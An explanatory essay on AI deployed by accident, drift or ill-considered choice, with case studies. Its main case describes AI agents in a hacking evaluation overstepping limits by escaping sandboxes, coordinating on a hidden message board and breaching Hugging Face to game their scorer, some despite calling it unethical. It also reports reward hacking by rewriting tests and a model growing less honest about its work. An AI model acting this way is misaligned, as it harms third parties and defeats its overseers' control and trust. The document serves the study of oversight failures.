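# Accidental and Unconsidered Deployment of Powerful AI, and Its Long-Run Effects

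## What counts as deploying a powerful AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) could shape humanity's long-run future without anyone having properly decided that it should. A company might start such a system by mistake, widen its authority one permission at a time, or give it an important role without weighing the consequences. This has become a practical concern because the companies that build the most capable AI also use it in their own research, where outsiders see little of what it does. In business, "deployment" usually means releasing a product to customers, but an AI can do a great deal before then.

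A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a page of text into an output. By itself, a model can only produce an output. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, files and networks. To make one, a developer adds software that carries out the model's instructions and feeds the results back to it. The same model can be harmless or powerful depending on what that software connects it to.

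*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, or better. Several frontier developers aim to build it. An AI could have lasting effects without being AGI, for instance if it were bad at management but very good at breaking into computer networks.

*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can occur without malice, as when an agent asked to make a program pass its tests rewrites the tests instead. Researchers call this a reward hack. Reward hacks are common enough that the evaluation nonprofit METR searches for them with software and then with human reviewers before it publishes a score, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

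### From training to release

In the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict a huge amount of text, one fragment at a time, and adjusts its weights slightly after each batch to make better predictions more likely. The model runs throughout this stage, but it only predicts text.

That changes with reinforcement learning. Here the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model learning to program writes files, runs commands and reads error messages, usually inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything else. It is already an agent at this stage, well before its training is finished. In September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation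 before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a requirement makes sense mainly if the hazards begin before release.

Developers next test what the model can do, though in practice they also test during training. Testers often want to see the worst a model can do, so they remove safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in cybersecurity tests, got past the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company.

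Tests also show how capable a model can be while it is still a project inside a company. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet it. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

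*Internal deployment* means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment, which is release to customers or the public, comes later or not at all. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's safety measures by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff are using them, and guards against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

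The stages overlap, because a company can use an early version in-house while it trains the next. Nothing technical forces it to add safeguards before doing so. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of internal deployment from the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that a developer can in principle deploy a system at any stage of its safety work.

### Unreleased and in use

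*Deployment* can be defined as using an AI system where its actions have effects beyond the measurement of its abilities. A company that has a model write code in a sandbox for a score is testing the model, but once the company uses code the model wrote, it has deployed the model, even if it has not released it to customers.

Some definitions are narrower. The policy paper in which OpenAI discusses the Hugging Face incident describes deployers as organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to "end users". On a natural reading, this excludes a company using its own model in its own laboratory. Laws differ on whether such internal use counts as deployment. The broader definition better suits the question of long-run effects, because those effects do not depend on whether the company sold anything.

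OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it, according to Stix and colleagues. If an employee had asked it during that time to rewrite part of the company's billing software, and a colleague had installed the result, customers' bills would have depended on a model they did not know existed. Something close to this happened at Meta, which kept a code-writing system called TestGen-LLM in-house but used it on Facebook and Instagram, which are open to the public.

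Stix and colleagues divide the permissions an internal AI system might have into three kinds. Access permission lets it read material such as the company's code or research results and use resources such as computing power. Write permission lets it create things, including code for training the next model. Execute permission lets it put its work into effect, for example by adding that code to the company's main software without human approval. An agent with all three could help build its successor and, if nobody had restricted it, change the systems that monitor it.

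They also give reasons to expect lighter safeguards inside a company than outside. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and a firm's reputation suffers less from a fault that only employees see. Researchers also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which companies keep from the public because these models comply with every request, including harmful ones. This argument rests on incentives. In 2025 Stix and colleagues found no public evidence of which permissions internal systems actually had, and they called their account speculative.

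OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described researchers running coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Large-scale internal use is therefore publicly documented at at least one company, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

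### What agents can do in late 2026

The best-known measure of how capable agents are is METR's *time horizon*. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR mostly gets these times by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

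p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p(t) is one half. Requiring higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter. If β were 1, the length of task an agent could finish 80% of the time would be a quarter of h.

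A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human used for comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and the tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. An agent with a ten-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do everything a professional does in ten hours.

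When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best model's horizon, the length of task it could complete, was about 50 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. She did not take the second number literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of hard tasks, and it later warned that its existing set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. For the November 2026 update, it added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that those skills are getting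 harder to measure. In METR's original chart, the best models' horizon doubled about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some abilities as still growing exponentially in the updated chart.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons' length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

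Models have done worse on work that is hard to check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest on its capability index, real tasks from its office. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. That counts against calling today's public models AGI.

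Figures from inside a frontier developer point the same way. In November OpenAI followed up its earlier post with OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish its researchers' tasks with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these numbers:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
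|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates are far below what even a twelve-hour horizon would suggest. The technology writer Ramez Naam emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

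Naam is probably right that METR's hours are a poor measure of how much of a researcher's job an agent can take over. But the internal figures are still relevant to deployment, because they describe agents doing real research work inside a frontier developer and roughly doubling their success rate in seven months. Even an agent that fails at a task has acted, and if it had permission to change things, some of its changes may remain.

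### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about accidental and unconsidered deployment rests on four premises. Together, they imply that an AI could settle part of humanity's future without a proper decision, and that existing defences don't rule this out. The first three are easy to accept because they are worded with "can" or "may", and almost anything is possible. They matter only if the events they describe are likely enough to justify a developer's or government's effort to prevent them.

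**1. An AI able to shape the future can be operating before anyone has made a considered decision that it should.** A decision is considered if someone with legitimate authority examines the evidence about what the system can do and what it pursues, takes account of everything it will be able to reach, and then agrees or refuses. The premise is false if developers always do this before a system that powerful first runs with tools. It is also false if that much power requires something only a deliberate act could supply, such as command of an army, because a model in a company's data centre would then lack that power however clever it was.

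**2. What it does in a limited time can last.** This is false if the effects fade once the AI is off, or if people can reverse them without too much effort or harm. A sceptic can point out that parliaments repeal laws, companies go bankrupt and engineers replace software. A defender of the premise has to name a particular effect and explain what would keep it in place for generations after the AI is off.

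**3. People may not stop the AI before the point of no return.** After this point, stopping the AI no longer undoes its main effects. For the premise to be false, either people would have to notice the problem early enough, agree to act, and have a working way to shut the system down, or the AI's effects would have to build up slowly enough for even a slow institution to act in time.

**4. Present rules and monitoring do not reliably prevent this.** Existing laws, company policies and monitoring systems may well catch many small failures. The premise is false only if they would also catch nearly every large one, including at the least careful frontier developer and in a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

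## Accident, drift and ill-considered choice

A powerful AI can come into use without a considered decision in three ways. In an *accidental deployment*, an AI system acts with real effects in a way that nobody decided to allow. In *drift*, people extend the AI's authority one decision at a time without deciding how much it should have in total. In an *ill-considered deployment*, someone knowingly gives an AI broad authority without adequate evidence or deliberation, or without legitimate authority to do so. *Unconsidered deployment* covers both drift and ill-considered deployment, because in both cases people choose to give the AI some authority.

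Four questions tell these routes apart, and separate them from a decision that someone made properly:

| | Who decided? | What did they decide? | On what evidence? | Did anyone ask if it should run at all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody, as far as the harmful activity goes | Something else, such as a test or an update | None about this activity | No |
| Drift | Several people at different times | One extension each | Evidence about that extension only | Not about the total |
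| Ill-considered deployment | A person or body one can name | To give the AI broad authority | Too little, or nobody weighed it | Perhaps, but not seriously, or without the right to answer |
| Considered deployment | Someone with legitimate authority | To allow everything the AI will be able to reach | Enough for the stakes | Yes, and the answer could have been no |

Nearly every accident involves a decision, such as running a test or installing an update, but it is still an accident if that decision didn't cover what the system went on to do. Drift is harder for the people involved to notice. Suppose a hospital lets an AI draft the staff rota in January, publish it in March and hire temporary nurses in June. Three managers have each made a sensible choice, and by summer the AI controls who is on the wards. If the hospital's director had handed over all of this in one afternoon after a good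 sales pitch, the deployment would have been ill-considered. If drift continues far enough, it reaches the points where people have to rely on AIs not trying to harm them (the trust handoff) or leave the important decisions to AIs in practice (the decision handoff).

Separate decisions by several organisations can also combine into a system that nobody chose. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them, and includes the "flash crash" of 2010 among its examples. Trading algorithms that many companies had each chosen for themselves interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

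"Adequate" evidence is the vaguest part of the scheme. A reasonable test is whether the evidence could have led the person deciding to refuse. OpenAI met this test for at least one decision, in September 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company dropped a release planned for October because the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. A decision against release still leaves open whether staff may keep using the model internally.

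The harm itself rarely shows whether it came from accident, drift or an ill-considered choice. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed the car's unreliable vision system, which would make the crash look like a pure accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched that brake off. They made this ill-considered choice because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

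### Theft, misuse and bad luck

If a thief copies a model and runs it, the thief has chosen to deploy it without the developer's agreement. The four questions therefore have clear answers, and the failure lies in the developer's security. A leak is harder to classify. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list accidental leaks alongside theft and point out that a leaked model is easy to copy and practically impossible to recall. Suppose an employee uploads a model's weights to a public website by mistake. The upload is an accident, but the weights are only a file until someone decides to run them. If the employee had instead connected a running agent to the public internet by mistake, the agent's first action there would have been an accidental deployment.

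In deliberate misuse, someone uses an AI for a purpose they know to be harmful or unethical. This can look like ill-considered deployment when the person also lacks legitimate authority, but the aim is different. A minister who puts an AI in charge of the tax system without asking parliament, hoping to cut waiting times, has made an ill-considered choice. Doing the same to bankrupt political opponents would be misuse, even if the minister had studied the evidence carefully.

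A well-considered deployment can also turn out badly. Critch and Russell's category "worse than expected" covers AI that its creators meant to have a large effect and that does harm by mistake. They sort cases by what the creators expected, so the category includes both developers who investigated thoroughly and developers who barely looked. Preventing these cases takes different measures, since a rule requiring evidence and a proper decision would help with careless developers, while careful ones needed better tests than anyone had. Whether a decision was ill-considered depends on what people knew, or could have found out, when they made it. Calling it ill-considered merely because it ended in disaster would be unfair and not very informative.

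### Why an aligned AI can take any of these routes

Misalignment can make each route more dangerous. After an accident, an agent with aims of its own might exploit the opening where another agent would stop. A misaligned agent could encourage drift by asking for permissions it doesn't need, or by behaving well until it has them. A leader who hands over authority in a hurry is unlikely to have checked the AI's goals. An accident can also cause misalignment, for example through a mistake in training.

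None of these routes requires a misaligned agent, though. An agent that does exactly what its users want can still act on a wrong address list, gain more and more authority because it is useful, or faithfully carry out a hasty government's instructions, some of which may be hard to reverse. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) explains that whether an agent is aligned depends on its model, but the people who deploy it decide how much it is allowed to do, so even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority.

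Some aligned AIs might notice that nobody had authorised them, and stop to ask. But they would need to know the facts, including whether their surroundings are real, and their developers would need to have trained them to ask. The cancelled Astra model had become worse at asking for authorisation while improving elsewhere, so better models don't automatically have this habit. Alignment probably makes accidents less severe, but it can't replace a human decision about whether to deploy the AI.

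### The reversed reward

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, reported a bug from their work at OpenAI. They were training a language model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Paid labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. From these choices the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to give a score r to any continuation y of a passage x. They then trained the language model to maximise

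R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to a continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The second term, called the KL penalty, discourages the model from moving away from ordinary English, and β sets how strongly. Without it, the model produced strings like "easily easily easily", which the reward model scored highly even though no reader would like them. With the penalty, the ideal model chooses continuations in proportion to ρ(y|x)·e^(r/β), so it favours fluent text that scores highly.

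While tidying the code, someone introduced an error that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing R as a whole usually produces gibberish, because it also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for abandoning ordinary English. But the same error reversed the sign of the KL penalty too, so it still acted as a penalty. Training therefore pushed the model towards ρ(y|x)·e^(−r/β), which is fluent text tilted towards the *lowest* scores. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage it started from was innocent. Careful labelling made this worse, because the reversed reward favoured such text more strongly when people marked it down more reliably.

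The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. Hendrycks and colleagues, who retell the story, say this happened overnight. They also mention hate-filled text, but the original account describes only sexual text. Ziegler and colleagues say the missing check was something like the "Andon cord" in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to halt the assembly line. The labellers could see what the model was writing, so one of them could have ended the run with a similar cord.

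This case barely counts as a deployment, because the model had no tools and the harm was that people had to read unpleasant text. It is better evidence of how training can fail. Most programming errors make a system worse at everything, and someone notices, but this small error produced a model that was good at the wrong thing. If the model had been an agent learning to use tools, it could have begun acting on its reversed aim while its developers slept.

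### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the details in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

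The software at fault, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders for the market. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing the on/off flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code onto the company's servers over several days but missed one of the eight.

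When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks.

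Several checks could have prevented this or cut it short. Nobody reviewed the technician's work, because Knight had no written procedure requiring it. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. SMARS had no control comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading.

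Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The technology team tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. Knight had no automatic halt and no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect, and it took about 45 minutes to stop the orders.

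Power Peg was ordinary software with no aims, so the case is weak evidence about how an AI would behave. It is more useful for understanding the people around such a system. At Knight, as in the reversed-reward case, the warning reached people who had no power to stop the system, or no reason to think that stopping it was their job.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted offensive replies on X, and its developers blamed an update that had brought discarded instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before they disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The case closely resembles Power Peg, though the explanation comes from the developers themselves.

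### Hard cases

The definitions depend on which effects a decision covers. A workable rule is that it covers those the decision-maker knew about or knowingly risked.

A researcher starts an agent on 23 December to clean up a dataset, expects it to take an hour, and goes home. The agent finishes, finds related tasks and works on them for ten days. She only decided to run it on one task for about an hour, so the rest of the deployment is accidental. If she had meant it to run unwatched until January with access to the whole laboratory, the deployment would be an ill-considered choice. If the laboratory had first approved running agents overnight, then at weekends, then over holidays, it would be drift.

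Something like this happened at Christmas 2025. The nonprofit Sage runs AI Village, a project in which AI agents with their own computers work towards a shared goal for hours every day. The programmer Simon Willison looked into the episode on his blog and found that the organisers had set random acts of kindness as the new goal for Christmas Day. The agents emailed strangers, including well-known computer scientists. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop." In its log of the project, AI Digest counted 157 acts and one confirmed positive response.

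The organisers had chosen the goal and had been running agents since April. Whether this was an accident depends on whether they had accepted that the agents might email strangers. Unwanted email was easy to foresee, which suggests an ill-considered choice, but the agents had so little authority that this is only a small-scale example of the cases that matter here.

**A test system with an unnoticed internet connection.** Testers tell a model to break into a simulated network, and nobody realises that the computer also has a route to the real internet. They chose to run the model only to measure it, so the test becomes an accidental deployment when one of the model's actions takes effect outside the simulation. Tests reached real systems in 2026, and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts the best-known case, the attack on Hugging Face.

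Something similar had also happened at Knight. In October 2011 it used test data for a weekend emergency drill, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote real prices. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million as a result.

If an engineer reports the connection on Friday and a manager runs the test on Saturday anyway, the deployment is ill-considered rather than accidental, because the manager knowingly risked real effects. A manager who should have checked the connection but didn't is negligent, but the deployment is still an accident.

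**A pilot scheme that nobody ends.** A city approves a six-month trial in which an AI decides which buildings its inspectors visit. Three years later, the AI is still deciding. This is drift, because it results from a series of small decisions to continue. Someone renews the licence each year, and someone else approves each new data source. It does not seem to be an accident, since everyone at city hall knows the system is there. It would be one only if the people responsible had lost track of it, for example because the manager had left and the payments were automatic.

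Companies lose track of AI agents. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, while only a fifth had any procedure for shutting down old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the numbers are rough and may well be too high. *Who Can Say No?* also explains that agents outlast their purpose because they store an instruction but not the reason for it, so they keep running after the person who wanted the work has moved on. An expiry date would at least force someone to decide whether an agent should continue.

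### Does "accident" excuse negligent managers?

The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the word "accident" is harmful because it makes a disaster sound unforeseeable, when the developers should have known better and some of them probably did. He thinks "misuse" doesn't fit either, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He argues that people are mostly somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He expects negligent and reckless deployment to be normal without regulation.

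Several people replied that calling something an accident does not imply that no one is to blame. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the field, noted that the US president's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame in its report. Krueger answered that he mainly objected to pairing "accident" with "misuse", as though these were the only possibilities.

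He is right about the pairing of "accident" with "misuse". Most of what worries him is ill-considered deployment, which is neither, and which includes cases where a manager knew of a serious risk and went ahead. He is less convincing about the word "accident" itself, because whether anyone decided to allow something is a separate question from whether anyone is to blame for it. Nobody at Knight decided to send millions of unwanted orders, yet the SEC found that the company had "willfully" broken the rules. In US securities law, that requires only that a person know what they are doing, not that they know it breaks a rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013).

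Managers are still responsible for limiting the harm from accidents, even if accidents are inevitable. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems because nobody can foresee every interaction between the parts. They conclude that organisations should concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes. A technician will eventually miss a server, for example, but the company can still have a second person check and make trading stop at a limit. After the 2011 loss, Knight fixed the system that had failed but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

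Krueger worries that blaming developers hides the incentives that push all of them to be less careful. The Uber crash supports his concern, since Uber's engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking under pressure from their superiors and from competitors. Telling engineers to be careful will therefore address only part of the cause.

Replacing "accident" with "recklessness" wouldn't solve this, and it has a drawback that Rob Bensinger raised in the same discussion. People who hear about recklessness examine their own thoughts, find nothing that feels reckless, and conclude that the risk is low. Five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive signed the certification that the market rules required, believing that the company's controls complied with those rules. He hadn't noticed that the certification didn't state this.

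## AI tests that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had decided that they should, and it took OpenAI more than a week to find out. The incident is the best available test of the first premise, that an AI able to shape the future can be operating before anyone has made a considered decision that it should. OpenAI has published a dated account of the warnings its staff received and how they responded, and outside investigators have analysed more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work.

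The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes and meant them to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they got past both restrictions.

### From the first note to the alarm

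The trouble began during training, weeks before the evaluation that led to the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI released alongside it give these dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the first note |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on a shared server, asking other agents for a missing file | 0 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through that server | 14 |
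| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff judge that the evaluation need not stop | 46 |
| 4–5 July | The server fails, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | 53–54 |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity evaluations | 56 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 57 |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 59–62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it | 65 |
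| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs | 68 |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, then says so publicly | 69–70 |

OpenAI's staff were first warned about six weeks before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the notes, which had grown into a message board, and saw agents on the internet, where they were not supposed to be. The automated alert followed a month later, 13 days before the agents began targeting Hugging Face and only a day after agents had gained administrator control of the shared server. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

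A week later the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. Responders then discovered how much control the agents had gained. They took the server offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed two days after OpenAI opened the incident, and the agents regained internet access within about a day.

On 10 July an attacker obtained credentials for Hugging Face accounts. Over the following weekend the attacker ran its own code on 41 of the company's servers, collected passwords and keys for internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents and says the company could not tell which model the agents ran on. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It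 found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI noticed a problem at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, nine days after the break-in began and six days after it ended. The alert concerned the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own systems, not the break-in itself. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by the next day, but it did not stop all use of the main model until 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family that it had overlooked.

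### Who knew what

People at OpenAI had collectively noticed most of the important facts before the break-in. The team that saw the message board in May also knew about the internet access. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board and knew that agents were using the server to move through the network. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The information had not passed between teams or from the on-call staff to the people above them.

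OpenAI doesn't explain the judgement of 27 June. A likely reason is that agents in ExploitGym are meant to hack things, so signs of hacking looked like a test going to plan. The odd behaviour may also have come to seem ordinary after weeks without obvious harm, a process sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

The July responders treated the outage as a security problem. They found a flaw, blocked it and reported it to the server software's developer, as a good security team would after a break-in. Someone who studied the behaviour of AI models might have asked whether agents that had worked this hard to get out once would look for another way out. OpenAI now concedes that such incidents don't fit neatly under "safety" or "security", and that responding to them takes specialists from several teams.

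On 17 July, Hugging Face described its attacker as a swarm of agents working from short-lived sandboxes, apparently with software made for security research. OpenAI, a worried customer, contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The agents were identified as OpenAI's own three days later, through login credentials that turned up in both companies' investigations.

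The attack was an accidental deployment because nobody at OpenAI had decided to allow it. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. Whoever approved it had evidence that certain routes were closed, but no evidence that the agents would stop looking for others. If those people had also known about the internet access in May, the restart would count as an ill-considered choice. OpenAI's account suggests that they didn't understand the significance of that access, which would make them negligent at worst.

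### Fewer safeguards than a product

OpenAI's products come with classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with hacking. In an evaluation of hacking ability, the classifiers would interrupt the model on nearly every task, and its score would show only that they worked. OpenAI needs to know what the model can do at its best to decide which safeguards the product should have, so it switched the classifiers off and relied on the sandbox.

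A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff would not have changed the scores. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI has improved the system with the benefit of hindsight. In any case, staff had seen the message board six weeks earlier.

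Products also include standing instructions to stay within bounds. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that these instructions, together with the software around its models in ChatGPT, could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But clear instructions alone would not have been enough, since the ExploitGym prompt already told agents to use only the intended flaw, and they spent days trying to get around that restriction.

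When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' guardrails blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. The attacking agents had run without these restrictions. The staff had to use an openly downloadable model on their own machines instead.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, so most never took part.

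Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but went ahead because it might help the group. A few refused. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

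The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw, which was impossible to exploit in some tasks. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

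Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. The attack ended before OpenAI, which was running the agents, had noticed anything.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI. It also agreed with the investigators to exclude the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its response. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and couldn't run the main model themselves.

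The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, analyse most of them. They caught it making errors and describing the agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

In OpenAI's favour, it twice invited the investigators back, and gave them far more transcripts for their third visit than before. The investigators took no payment, and they say that, apart from the removals noted in the text, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also admit that some editorial choices reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation* argued that the law should require access like that of the US board that investigates plane crashes, at least for serious incidents.

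These limits matter a good deal for the first premise, which is about human decisions. The investigation is strong evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but almost everything known about who at OpenAI knew what, and why they let the runs continue, comes from OpenAI itself. Its account is embarrassing, which makes it more believable, but the company names no decision-makers and gives few reasons. More may come out through the courts. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve its internal documents.

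### Anthropic, Meta and Google

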